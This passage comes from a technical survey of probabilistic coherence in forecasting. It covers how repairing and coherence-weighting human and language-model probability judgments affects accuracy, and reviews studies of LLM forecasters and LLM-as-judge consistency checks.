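Most of this improvement required no insight into the case. When Mandel and colleagues replaced the analysts' answers with random numbers between 0 and 1, repair cut the error from 0.33 to 0.21, about the same proportion as for the analysts. Someone who ignored the evidence and gave each tribe a probability of 0.25 would have had an error of 0.135, slightly lower than the analysts' 0.15 after repair. Shuffling each analyst's four repaired numbers among the tribes raised the average error only from 0.13 to 0.16, so the numbers were a poor guide to which tribe was more likely.

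Repairing and pooling the analysts' probabilities cut the error by 61%, to about 0.09, well below the error from assigning equal probabilities. Each analyst's probabilities contained a weak signal and a lot of noise. Repair removed only the noise that made the sum too high, and pooling brought out what the analysts knew.

### Giving coherent people more say

Coherence weighting averages everyone's repaired answers, giving more weight to people whose answers needed less repair. It requires only at least two logically related questions, while other weighting methods require a record of each forecaster's past accuracy or an extra test.

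Let ι be a person's incoherence, the square root of the sum of squared changes in the repair. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, compare three formulas from earlier studies:

- exponential: weight = e^(−βι)
- linear: weight = ((ι_max − ι) / ι_max)^β, where ι_max belongs to the least coherent person in the group
- rank: weight = (1 / rank)^β, where the most coherent person has rank 1

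β sets how much incoherence lowers a person's weight. At β = 0, everyone counts equally, and at very high values only the most coherent people count. Mandel and colleagues used the exponential formula with β = 5. With that formula, the judge of the agent's report, whose incoherence is √0.004, or about 0.063, would get a weight of 0.73. An analyst who answered 0.5 for all four tribes would have an incoherence of 0.50 and a weight of 0.08.

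In the largest test, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues used nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from around 16,000 people (*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, 2011). They weighted each person's estimates by two measures of that person's likely credibility. The resulting forecasts were significantly more accurate than those from unweighted repair and took about as long to compute. Both methods included repair and pooling, so the improvement came from the weights.

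In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski, Olson, Mandel and Twardy reported an improvement of up to 30% over a plain average from repair and weighting combined. In two of their experiments, 58 students judged statements on 60 topics. On the first moon landing, for example, they gave the probabilities that the first man on the moon was Neil Armstrong, that he was not Armstrong, that he was Buzz Aldrin, and that he was either Armstrong or Aldrin.

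Collins and colleagues reanalysed these data to isolate the effect of weighting. They used repaired answers throughout and measured absolute error, which an equal-weighted average can't reduce on factual questions. For example, if two people give a true statement probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, their errors are 0.4 and 0.2. The average forecast of 0.7 has an error of 0.3, which is the average of their errors. In the best case, weighting lowered the error by 21.4%.

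This is the best result from many combinations of formula, harshness and group size, and two features of the analysis make it look better than it is. The simulated group had 100 members drawn from only about 30 real students, so the same people appeared several times. Forecasters can also lower their expected absolute error by exaggerating, as the example of the forecaster who believes 0.6 shows, and Collins and colleagues found that harsh weighting tends to select people who are both coherent and certain. Exaggeration can't explain all the benefit of coherence methods, though, because Karvetski and colleagues scored their forecasts by squared error.

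Weighting by coherence reliably improved the forecasts, though the size of the improvement is uncertain. When students answered the four questions on a topic far apart, with all the other topics in between, the weighted forecasts beat the unweighted ones in all 1,000 simulated groups of 11 people. When they answered the four in a row, it took groups of 27 to get the same result, and the gains were smaller. Collins and colleagues think that students who don't know the answer can still give coherent probabilities when the questions are in a row, but that when the questions are far apart, the coherent students are mostly those who know the answer. If so, a developer who wants to weight judges by coherence should avoid anything that makes coherence easy, such as putting related questions in one conversation.

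A second reanalysis found a reduction of up to 38.0%. It used probability judgments from 2,858 people about two fictional species of turtle, based on statistics from which Bayes' theorem gives the exact answers. Applying the theorem makes the judgments both coherent and correct, so the larger gain is unsurprising and a poor guide to questions that logic alone can't answer.

### When weighting fails

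Weighting people by coherence fails most simply when someone answers 50% to everything. Four people did so in the turtle experiments, and their answers happened to be coherent, with an average error of about 0.25. The weighting that penalized incoherence most gave them as much weight as anyone who had solved the problem. Larger groups were more likely to include one of them, so in one condition, groups of 100 did worse than groups of 25.

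Karvetski and colleagues dealt with this by using the rule for sums instead of the complement rule. A student who gives 0.5 to both "Armstrong" and "not Armstrong" satisfies the complement rule. If the same student also gives 0.5 to "Aldrin" and 0.5 to "Armstrong or Aldrin", the answers break the rule for sums, which requires "Armstrong or Aldrin" to get 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Leaving the complement rule out of the weights made the forecasts more accurate.

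People who are certain and wrong are harder to detect. A student who is sure that Aldrin was the first man on the moon gives probability 0 to Armstrong, 1 to Aldrin and 1 to "Armstrong or Aldrin". These answers are perfectly coherent, so no rule for weighting people by coherence will lower the student's weight.

Weights set on one subject also work poorly on another. When Collins and colleagues weighted the students by their coherence on the other 59 topics, the benefit was small and irregular if related questions were far apart, and almost absent if they came in a row. Weighting by coherence on other questions worked better in the turtle experiments, where the same theorem solves every problem. Fan and colleagues found a similar limit in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (2019), where they compared asking people for probabilities directly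 with asking how likely one event is relative to another. Repair improved accuracy every time, but the benefit of weighting varied with the formula and the way of asking, and it was weaker on unrelated questions than on those used to set the weights.

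## Does incoherence show which judgments are wrong?

If a judge estimates the probability of a claim in two ways and the answers differ by r, at least one answer is off by r/2 or more. If both were closer than that to the correct probability, they would differ by less than r. The judge of the agent's report gave "contains a false statement" a probability of 0.45 directly and 0.55 through the subcategories, so at least one of these answers is off by at least 0.05.

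The argument holds whatever the correct probability is, so it can't show which answer is wrong. The direct answer is exactly right if the correct probability is 0.45, but both answers are far too low if it is 0.90. When the two answers agree, the guaranteed error is zero, but both could still be wrong.

The same reasoning applies to a whole set of answers. The correct probabilities are coherent, so the judge's answers are at least as far from them as from the nearest coherent set. For the agent's report, making the judge's four answers coherent required changing at least one of them by 0.033 or more, so at least one is wrong by at least 0.033.

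These guarantees tend to be small. Jev's average gap of 0.064 on negations guarantees an error of only 0.032. In the artificial population where the correct probability was 0.694, Jev's answers of 0.84 and 0.97 guarantee an error of at least 0.065, but they were too high by 0.146 and 0.276. Most of the error was common to both answers, so comparing them can't reveal it.

### Contradictory verdicts

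Contradictions between verdicts are more informative, because a verdict is either right or wrong. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi et al., 2025) applies this to programs that language models write. If each input has one correct output and two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one program is wrong. The chance that two randomly drawn programs disagree is therefore at most twice the chance that a single randomly drawn program is wrong.

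In one study, 16 models each wrote ten programs per task for two sets of coding tasks. Disagreement among a model's programs revealed 69% of the tasks on which it made errors in one set and 66% in the other, with no false alarms. On the remaining tasks with errors, about a third, the programs agreed with one another and were wrong. Drawing 50 programs per task instead of ten raised the share of these tasks detected by 8 percentage points.

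Feng and colleagues make a similar argument about judges that compare answers in pairs. If the correct verdicts form a single ranking, a judge has made at least as many mistakes as the smallest number of verdicts that must change for the rest to fit a ranking. On the hard version of their SAGE suite, an average of 4.08 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 30 verdicts per question had to change, so at least 13.6% of its verdicts were wrong. The true share could be much higher, since the verdicts of a judge that always preferred the worse answer would already fit a ranking.

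### Ten checks on the forecasters of 2024

Logic guarantees only these minimum errors, so we need experiments to find out whether less coherent models are also less accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* tested this on models that are now old.

Paleka and colleagues needed questions with known answers about events after the models' training data ended. They took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and used 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. Questions based on news tend to have the answer "yes" because they describe things that happened, so the model also changed some of the people, places or organisations in the questions. An AI search service supplied the answers, with an error rate below 5%.

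GPT-4o then wrote logically related questions. For example, given one question about a US law on AI and another about a Canadian AI policy, it would write a third asking whether both would happen. A model also rated how relevant the paired questions were to each other, to avoid combining unrelated topics, such as SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest. In a separate step, a model rejected sets that lacked the intended relation, such as a "negation" whose conditions for a yes didn't match the original question's.

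Eight models answered each question in a separate request. Some did so both with and without instructions to reason first, which made 15 forecasters. The models ranged from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to OpenAI's o1-preview. Most forecasters answered 5,000 sets of related questions, 500 for each of ten checks. The table shows how strongly a forecaster's average violation correlated with its Brier score. A positive number means that less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate. Each cell gives the correlation for the arbitrage metric first, then for the frequentist metric.

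| Rule | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60, 0.67 | −0.36, −0.13 |
| Two wordings get the same answer | 0.57, 0.61 | 0.13, 0.24 |
| P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.21, 0.30 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.02, 0.06 |
| "A and B" lies within its bounds | 0.68, 0.72 | 0.54, 0.71 |
| "A or B" lies within its bounds | 0.14, 0.24 | −0.24, −0.31 |
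| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20, 0.67 | 0.63, 0.77 |
| Product rule, two events | 0.92, 0.87 | 0.71, 0.69 |
| Product rule, three events | 0.78, 0.71 | 0.75, 0.69 |
| Law of total probability | 0.20, 0.77 | −0.11, 0.06 |
| All ten together | 0.62, 0.85 | 0.49, 0.66 |

The paper's two main plots show correlations of 0.85 and 0.49, the highest and lowest of the four overall figures. Among the 40 correlations for single rules, only one exceeds 0.9 and five are negative. The product rule was a good guide to which judgments were wrong on both sets of questions. The complement rule, which is probably the easiest to test, was a fair guide on one set and misleading on the other.

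One possible explanation is hedging. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question satisfies seven of the ten rules but breaks both product rules and the rule for "B and not A". On the news questions, these three rules had the highest correlations under the arbitrage metric. The pattern is weaker on the forecasting-site questions, where the rule for "B and not A" had a correlation of only 0.20 under the same metric.

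The main plots contain only 14 forecasters for one set and 12 for the other, and several share a model. With 12 forecasters, a correlation of 0.49 could easily arise by chance. Paleka and colleagues dropped forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, though including them would probably have strengthened the correlations. They also note that better models may simply be better at both coherence and forecasting. But error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated with the Brier score at only 0.55 and 0.38, so coherence was the better predictor in this sample.

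A later result also suggests that the complement rule is a poor proxy for forecasting skill. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) repeated the checks on a small Qwen model before and after training it to forecast. After training, average violations under the arbitrage metric fell by 75% for the bounds on "A and B" but rose by 46% for the complement rule.

### Choosing a model and finding a bad answer

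A correlation between coherence and accuracy across models can help a developer choose a judge. It doesn't show that a given judge's incoherent answers are more likely to be wrong than its coherent ones, because even the most coherent model's errors could be equally common in both.

Other tests have found strong correlations across models. Andrews and Sarkar found a correlation of 0.91 for stock forecasts. Feng and colleagues compared the inconsistency of 13 judges with the judges' error rates on two benchmarks that have reference answers, and found correlations between 0.79 and 0.89. Those judges ranged from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and such a wide range of ability makes a high correlation more likely.

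The evidence about single answers is thinner, though Potash found that larger residuals went with larger errors within every model.

More consistent models can also make more mistakes. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models for consistency between what they produced and how they then evaluated it. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then tries to answer the new question. The more consistent models repeated more medical mistakes from a list that doctors had confirmed, even after adjustment for their scores on medical exam questions. Within a single model, however, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes about that concept (p = 0.66).

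Self-agreement is a different property from coherent probabilities, and ten models is a small sample. Much of the association came from one test, in which a model must write a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then evaluate it. A model that approves nearly everything it reads can look consistent on tests of this kind, and Mancoridis and Hitzig say they have not fully separated this tendency from consistency. Still, their result is a reason not to choose a judge by self-agreement alone.

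### Forecasts that obey the rules but don't fit together

FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, says in *The best forecasters agree with themselves* that current agents rarely fail simple logical checks, but it gives no figures. Other evidence is mixed. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most language models did very well on checks of mutually exclusive outcomes and nested thresholds. Potash had seven frontier models give probabilities for the possible states of a hidden cause, and these typically summed to within 0.02 of 1, even though the models gave them in separate requests. But the forecasters that Filbry and colleagues tested often broke simple rules when questioned in separate chats.

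FutureSearch therefore looks for subtler conflicts. In its example, an agent gives 8% to Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine and 7% to Russia invading Austria. These numbers satisfy the nesting rule, but they imply an 88% chance that Austria is invaded if Russia invades another European country. An ordinary check would catch the problem if someone asked the agent for that conditional probability. If the agent answered 2%, the product rule would require 0.16% for Austria rather than 7%.

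FutureSearch tested nine agents on 1,430 yes/no questions. Each agent researched in a frozen copy of the web, so it had to forecast events whose outcomes FutureSearch already knew. A reviewing model then read the agent's forecasts in date order, looked for groups of forecasts that were inconsistent with each other and revised them. The measure of inconsistency is the average change the reviewer made per question, in percentage points.

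The revision needed ranged from 0.96 points per question for the agent built on Claude Opus 5, which was the most accurate, to 2.04 points for the one built on Claude Sonnet 5, which was the least accurate. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. Opus 5's training data ended closest to the dates of the questions, but FutureSearch looked for signs that the data included the outcomes and found none.

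The consistency measure showed a statistically significant difference in 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 for the Brier score. This shows that the measure is precise, but not that it is a good guide to accuracy, since the average length of an agent's answers might distinguish the agents just as well.

The revised forecasts are better evidence about individual answers. Revision improved the Brier score of all nine agents, by 0.0003 to 0.0031, and four of the improvements were statistically significant. The average gain was 0.0048 on the forecasts that the reviewer changed. The flagged forecasts therefore tended to be wrong in the direction that the reviewer suspected, though the gains were small.

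These results depend on the reviewer's knowledge of the world as well as on logic, because the reviewer has to know something about the world to find Austria an implausible target. The number of points moved therefore partly measures how far an agent disagrees with the reviewer, and disagreement with a well-informed reviewer would predict inaccuracy even if the agent's forecasts were perfectly coherent. FutureSearch could separate the effect of incoherence from that of disagreement by having the same reviewer revise each forecast without seeing the others, but it reports no such comparison.

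### Close comparisons and clear ones

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that inconsistency is a poor guide to how well a judge can rank texts. They studied verdicts on pairs of texts, not probabilities. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of such comparisons, the chance that a judge prefers one text to another is

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)),

where Δ is the difference in their quality. If Δ is 0.1, the chance is 52.5%, and two independent verdicts will contradict each other about half the time. If Δ is 3, the chance is 95%, and they will do so about 9% of the time. A judge's probabilities can therefore be perfectly coherent while its verdicts on close pairs keep changing. These changes do little harm to a ranking, because swapping two texts of nearly equal quality hardly alters it.

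In a simulation, Brocai and Becker had every judge agree with human verdicts 60% of the time and varied only which pairs the judges got wrong. The rankings became much less accurate as more of the errors fell on pairs with a clear winner.

Six small language models then judged 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and 200 student essays with human grades. Each model judged every pair in both orders. The table shows how well four measures of consistency predicted a model's ranking accuracy across the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

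| Measure | Correlation with ranking accuracy | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both orders, all pairs | 0.56 | 0.198 |
| Same verdict, closest quarter of pairs | 0.25 | 0.892 |
| Same verdict, clearest quarter of pairs | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Share of triples that fit no ranking | −0.61 | 0.174 |

Google's Gemma-3-4B is the most extreme case, keeping its verdict on only 22% of the pairs of school texts when their order changed, compared with 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the two models' rankings correlated about equally well with the teachers' (0.68 and 0.69).

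With 12 data points, the test could easily miss a moderate relationship, and the overall correlation of 0.56 is statistically compatible with the higher correlations Feng and colleagues found. The tasks also differed. One of Feng and colleagues' benchmarks pairs a correct answer with an appealing wrong one, so each verdict is clearly right or wrong. Brocai and Becker scored whole rankings, in which errors on close pairs matter little. A developer who acts on single verdicts can't count on errors averaging out as they can in a ranking.

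The measure that predicted accuracy best is also hard to use without human labels, because Brocai and Becker used human ratings to decide which pairs were clear. Their result therefore doesn't provide a way to find weak judges when nobody knows the right answers.

### Coherence from declining to commit

A model can also pass a coherence check by giving uninformative answers. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, tested four small open models on 204 logic problems. In each problem, a set of premises proves a claim, disproves it or leaves it open. The researchers asked each model whether the premises prove the claim and, separately, whether the premises prove its negation. At most one of the answers can be yes, and both can be no, so the two probabilities of "yes" may sum to less than 1 but not to more. The violation is the amount by which the sum exceeds 1.

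| Model | Average sum | Average violation | Problems decided | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.115 | 0.025 | 7.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.674 | 0.166 | 30.9% | 40.2% |
| Phi-2 | 1.164 | 0.195 | 41.7% | 44.1% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.698 | 0.698 | 79.4% | 34.3% |

Qwen2.5-3B looks by far the most coherent, but only because it answered "no" to nearly everything. It reached a decision on about 15 problems, although the premises settled 142. TinyLlama had the opposite fault and broke the rule on every problem. Phi-2, the most accurate model, had an average violation nearly eight times that of Qwen2.5-3B.

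The check is easy to pass because it penalizes only sums above 1. Li and colleagues' negation test also counted sums below 1, so it detected when Qwen3.8-27B rejected both statements in a pair. For the logic problems, adding a third question about whether the premises leave the claim undecided would let the check detect such rejections too. Exactly one of the three possibilities holds, so a model that answers "no" to all of them would break the rule for partitions.

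### What a failed or a passed check justifies

If a judge fails a check, a developer can conclude that at least one answer is wrong by a known minimum amount, provided that the questions concern the same event and evidence. If the gap is larger than the variation in the judge's repeated answers, asking again is unlikely to remove it. A closer look is most justified when the two answers fall on opposite sides of a decision threshold, because they then support different actions. But the gap doesn't show which answer is better, and in Potash's test that depended on the model.

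Judgments that pass a coherence check can still be inaccurate. When the two routes in Potash's test agreed to within 0.1 in log-odds, the direct answers were off by an average of 0.21 to 0.41, depending on the model, or about 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%.

Passing a coherence check can still lower the chance of an error, by an amount that depends on how often wrong answers fail the check. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 coding tasks wrong, and disagreement among its programs exposes 20 of those errors, about the rate that Valentin and colleagues found. Of the 80 tasks that pass, 10 are wrong, so a pass reduces the chance of an error from 30% to 12.5%. The reduction is smaller if a judge can pass by answering 50% or "no" to everything.

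## Does enforcing coherence make language models more accurate?

Projection always lowers the total squared error of incoherent probabilities, but the gain is often small and can come from claims that a developer added only to check coherence. Experiments can test whether coherence improves the answers people need. The most thorough one is *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), which tested forecasts of real events, not judgments of AI behaviour.

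### A model that reads the forecaster's reasoning

Yuan and colleagues group each question with related ones written by Claude Opus 4.7. The model writes the question's complement and a chain of nested questions, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1% of the vote and by at least 5%. Where it can, it also writes questions about the other possible outcomes, so that exactly one outcome in the set must occur. Each group has about seven questions on average, including the original.

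OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then forecasts each question separately. It can search the web, but only for pages older than the question. It returns a probability, a short explanation, and lists of reasons for and against.

Finally, a smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads the questions, probabilities and reasoning of the whole cluster and answers yes or no about one question in it. The revised forecast is a next-token readout of that answer. The model revises each question in a separate request, so its forecasts can still be incoherent. Yuan and colleagues trained it to minimize

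loss = 0.33 × Brier score + 0.34 × proximity + 0.33 × consistency.

The Brier score covers only the original questions, because the outcomes of most generated questions are unknown. Proximity is the average squared change from GPT-5.1's forecasts. Consistency is an average over the relations in a batch of questions. A complement pair or a partition contributes the squared difference between 1 and the sum of its probabilities. A nested chain contributes five times the average amount by which a question's probability exceeds that of the next, broader question.

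Suppose GPT-5.1 gives an event 0.90 and its complement 0.20, and the event happens. If the batch contains only this pair, four possible revisions have these losses:

| Revised forecasts | Brier score | Proximity | Consistency | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.20 (no change) | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0066 |
| 0.85 and 0.15 (projection) | 0.0225 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0083 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 | 0 | 0.0050 |
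| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.1250 | 0 | 0.1250 |

The best of the four keeps the better forecast and corrects the worse one. Compromising between the two forecasts scores worse here than leaving them contradictory, so training rewards the model for working out which forecast to trust.

The test used ForecastBench, a public benchmark of yes/no questions. Half the weight goes to 243 questions from prediction markets and half to 1,344 questions from databases of information such as economic statistics and share prices. ForecastBench released all these questions between May 10 and July 5, 2026, after the Qwen model came out.

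GPT-5.1's original forecasts were far from coherent. The root-mean-square distance of the summed probabilities from 1 was 0.22 for complement pairs and 0.47 for partitions. The trained model reduced these distances to 0.07 and 0.15, and the Brier score on the original questions fell from 0.152 to 0.138. The next table compares this method with alternatives and with versions that lack one component. "Sum violations" covers complements and partitions.

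| Method | Brier score | Sum violations | Nesting violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No consistency term in the loss | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten runs of one question in place of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Plain average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 as the reader | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
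| Full method without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the numbers obey the rules | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

### Coherence, information and extra samples

Coherence explains little of the 9.3% gain. Projection removed every violation but gained only 2.8%. Dropping the consistency term from the loss left far more violations but did not measurably reduce accuracy, since the difference between −9.3% and −9.7% is well within chance (p = 0.70).

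The reasoning mattered much more. Without it, the trained model still removed about 80% of the violations, but its accuracy gain shrank to 2.7%, almost the same as projection's. This may be roughly the largest gain possible from the probabilities alone.

The two versions that used GPT-5.1 as the reader support the same conclusion. When GPT-5.1 saw the questions, the forecasts and the rules, but not the reasoning behind the forecasts, it produced perfectly coherent numbers that were 4.0% less accurate than the originals. When it saw the reasoning, its numbers were 5.8% more accurate than the originals but almost as incoherent. The prompts also differed in other ways, since only the first listed the rules and asked for all the numbers at once.

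Extra samples account for another large part of the gain. Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 on the same question gained 6.6%, and the gap between this and the full method could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The full method uses a similar number of forecasts, about seven for a cluster of seven questions. The extra forecasts did not have to be about related questions, since a model trained to read ten runs of the same question, with their reasoning, gained 8.9%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the full method (p = 0.78). The related questions did make the results more coherent.

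Yuan and colleagues did not test a model trained to read the reasoning from a single run. That test would show how much of the gain requires extra runs. A developer who wants both accuracy and exact coherence could average ten runs and then project the averages, but Yuan and colleagues tested these steps only separately.

The significance tests probably make the differences look more certain than they are. Many of the database questions are the same question with different end dates, so their outcomes are related, but the tests treat them as independent. This slightly weakens the evidence for the gains.

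### Why projection gained so little

The theorem about projection concerns the total error over all the questions, while ForecastBench scores only the original ones. GPT-5.1 was noticeably worse at the complements, with a Brier score of 0.176 compared with 0.152 for the original questions. Coherent forecasts for an event and its complement always have the same Brier score, so a repair brings the two to a common value. If the repair uses only the pair, this value is the average of the two scores minus a quarter of the average squared violation:

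(0.152 + 0.176) / 2 − 0.047 / 4 ≈ 0.152.

So the complements would improve by about 14% and the original questions would not improve. The 2.8% gain from projection must depend on the partitions and nested questions.

In a nested pair described by Yuan and colleagues, a forecaster gives a probability of 0.40 to a candidate winning by at least 1% and 0.50 to the same candidate winning by at least 5%. Projection sets both to 0.45. If the correct probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts become more accurate. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the total squared error still falls, from 0.040 to 0.025, but the first forecast was correct before projection and is wrong after it. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence about the election, some of which is in the explanations that accompany the forecasts.

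### Betting against the forecaster's own answers

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* describes an earlier attempt that used no reasoning. Its system, ArbitrageForecaster, takes a question, writes one or more related ones, and has a base model give a probability for each. It then treats these probabilities as market prices and calculates how a bettor would move them to earn the largest guaranteed profit. The resulting prices are coherent, and the system returns the one for the original question.

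This means averaging the log-odds of P(A) and 1 − P(not A) for a complement, and of the two answers for a rewording. Paleka and colleagues also applied these adjustments to the adjusted probabilities, up to four layers deep. For the law of total probability, they instead added up to four new related events, one at a time.

The base model was GPT-4o-mini, which is now old. The table shows average violations on the news questions, measured by the logarithmic arbitrage metric, before adjustment and after four steps.

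| Rule used to adjust | That rule | Product rule, two events | All ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complement | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.062 → 0.131 | 0.030 → 0.046 | 0.185 → 0.201 |
| Two wordings | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.062 → 0.071 | 0.030 → 0.026 | 0.185 → 0.175 |
| Law of total probability | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.062 → 0.040 | 0.030 → 0.017 | 0.185 → 0.173 |

Each adjustment made the forecaster more coherent on the rule that the adjustment used, but Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement in coherence on the other rules or in accuracy.

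The complement adjustment need not improve other kinds of coherence. It adjusts the forecast for A by comparing it with the forecast for "not A", without using the forecast for "A and B", so it does not enforce the product rule. It can also make violations of that rule worse, because it changes the forecasts for A, B and "A and B" by different amounts.

Even the rule in use does not guarantee coherent answers, because it adjusts each answer using a different rewording instead of adjusting the whole set together. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording, and 0.7 to a rewording of that rewording. The adjusted answers to the first two are about 0.55 and 0.65, which still disagree.

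Whether enforcing coherence improves accuracy depends on how accurate the borrowed answer is. Borrowing from the negated question made GPT-4o-mini's Brier score about 9% worse. This would make sense if the model was bad at negated questions, as GPT-5.1 was, but Paleka and colleagues did not score those questions separately. Averaging log-odds does not explain the loss by itself, because borrowing from a reworded question uses the same formula and improved the score by about 5%. Joy's classifiers followed a similar pattern. Rebuilding answers from broad categories helped Laya, whose direct answers were poor, and hurt Jev, whose broad-category answers were poor.

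Enforcing the law of total probability is a partial exception to the paper's overall conclusion. It lowered the average violation of all ten rules and improved the Brier score by about 6%. Each step adds three new forecasts, including the chance of A if some other event happens and the chance if it doesn't. The improvement may therefore come from extra samples and from considering the question more broadly, as it seems to in Yuan and colleagues' test. The 6% figure comes from one small model, and the paper gives no margin of error for it.

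Cost limited the experiment to a few rules. Using all ten takes 49 language model calls per question. Four nested layers would take 49⁴ calls, or nearly six million, and cost an estimated $2,500 per question even with a cheap model.

### Probabilities recovered from inside the model

A model's written probabilities might be less accurate than the information it has internally. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) tried to recover this information using the complement rule. Their questions were about dice, so every correct probability was known.

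They gave Google's Gemma-2-9b 1,728 questions, such as the probability of rolling a 5 on a six-sided die, along with the complement of each. For every question, they recorded the model's embedding, the long list of numbers that represents the text inside the model just before it produces its answer. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to reduce each embedding to ten numbers.

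Training alternated between two tasks. In one, the network reconstructed the original embedding from the ten numbers. In the other, it flipped the sign of the first number, kept the other nine unchanged, and had to produce the embedding of the complement. Log-odds also change sign between an event and its complement, because logit(1 − p) = −logit(p), so Zhu and colleagues interpreted the first number as log-odds and converted it to a probability. Training used neither the correct probabilities nor the ones Gemma wrote.

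The results below are for 480 new questions and their complements. Squared error is measured against the correct probability, not an outcome of 0 or 1.

| Source of the probabilities | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Correlation with the truth | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Written answers, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from embeddings | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
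| Recovered without the sign-flip task | 0.346 | 0.72 | 0.114 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the written ones but no more accurate. The written answers had lower squared error, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.12). The two sets had a correlation of 0.90, so the autoencoder seems to have recovered largely the same information that was already in Gemma's written answers.

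Adjusting the written answers with arithmetic works at least as well as using the recovered probabilities. Rescaling the answers removed nearly all the incoherence, though it apparently raised the squared error. A least-squares repair would have lowered the squared error by at least 0.137² / 4, to 0.088 or less. This repair would have done better than the recovered probabilities on both coherence and squared error, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

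Gemma did become significantly more accurate and more coherent when Zhu and colleagues asked it about an event and its complement in the same prompt and let it reason before answering. This result doesn't separate the effect of seeing the two questions together from the effect of reasoning.

### Training a model to be coherent

According to Andrews, Betz and Richardson (2023) showed that self-training, in which a model learns from its own output, made language models trained on synthetic data more coherent. A result on synthetic data doesn't show whether the same training would make a forecaster or judge more accurate about the world.

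Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, fine-tuned models for coherence across repeated answers to one question, rather than across logically related claims. They had a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row while it could see its earlier answers. These answers contain no new information about the world, so they shouldn't move the model's probabilities in a predictable direction. If θₙ is the model's distribution over the options after n answers, the expected value of θₙ₊ₖ should equal θₙ for every k. A sequence with this property is called a martingale.

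Llama-3.1-8B broke this rule at first. On a commonsense question, its average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. One remedy was to add a few "seed" answers to the prompt, taken from the model's own answers to the plain question. The other was to fine-tune the model with a loss that pulls the early distributions toward the ones it reaches a few answers later. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the drift, and combining it with seeds reduced it most.

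The table gives Llama's accuracy and its Brier score, summed over the options, on three sets of exam-style questions.

| Method | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 61.2%, 0.563 | 80.5%, 0.298 | 78.0%, 0.345 |
| Five seeds | 61.2%, 0.509 | 80.7%, 0.328 | 78.0%, 0.432 |
| Fine-tuned, one seed | 62.3%, 0.502 | 81.5%, 0.357 | 78.0%, 0.354 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 62.2%, 0.512 | 80.5%, 0.287 | 77.0%, 0.330 |

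The model chose the right option about equally often in every row. With fine-tuning and five seeds, the Brier score improved by 4% to 9%, but with one seed it got worse on two of the three sets. The gains seem to come from less extreme probabilities. On TinyMMLU, the average logarithmic penalty fell from 5.49 for the plain question to 1.27 after fine-tuning with five seeds. This kind of drop happens when a model stops giving correct options probabilities near zero. Kim and colleagues conclude that less drift does not always mean better calibration.

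Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit as a training penalty. A developer would generate events whose logical relations are known, collect the model's probabilities, solve the linear program, and penalize any profit. The developer wouldn't need to know the correct answers, so the supply of training questions is practically unlimited. A second model could look for questions on which the first is incoherent, and including several wordings of each question would extend the penalty to contradictions between wordings. Andrews has not tested any of these ideas. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) also proposes extra reward signals for training forecasters, which Andrews describes as based on consistency.

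### Penalties that uninformative answers satisfy

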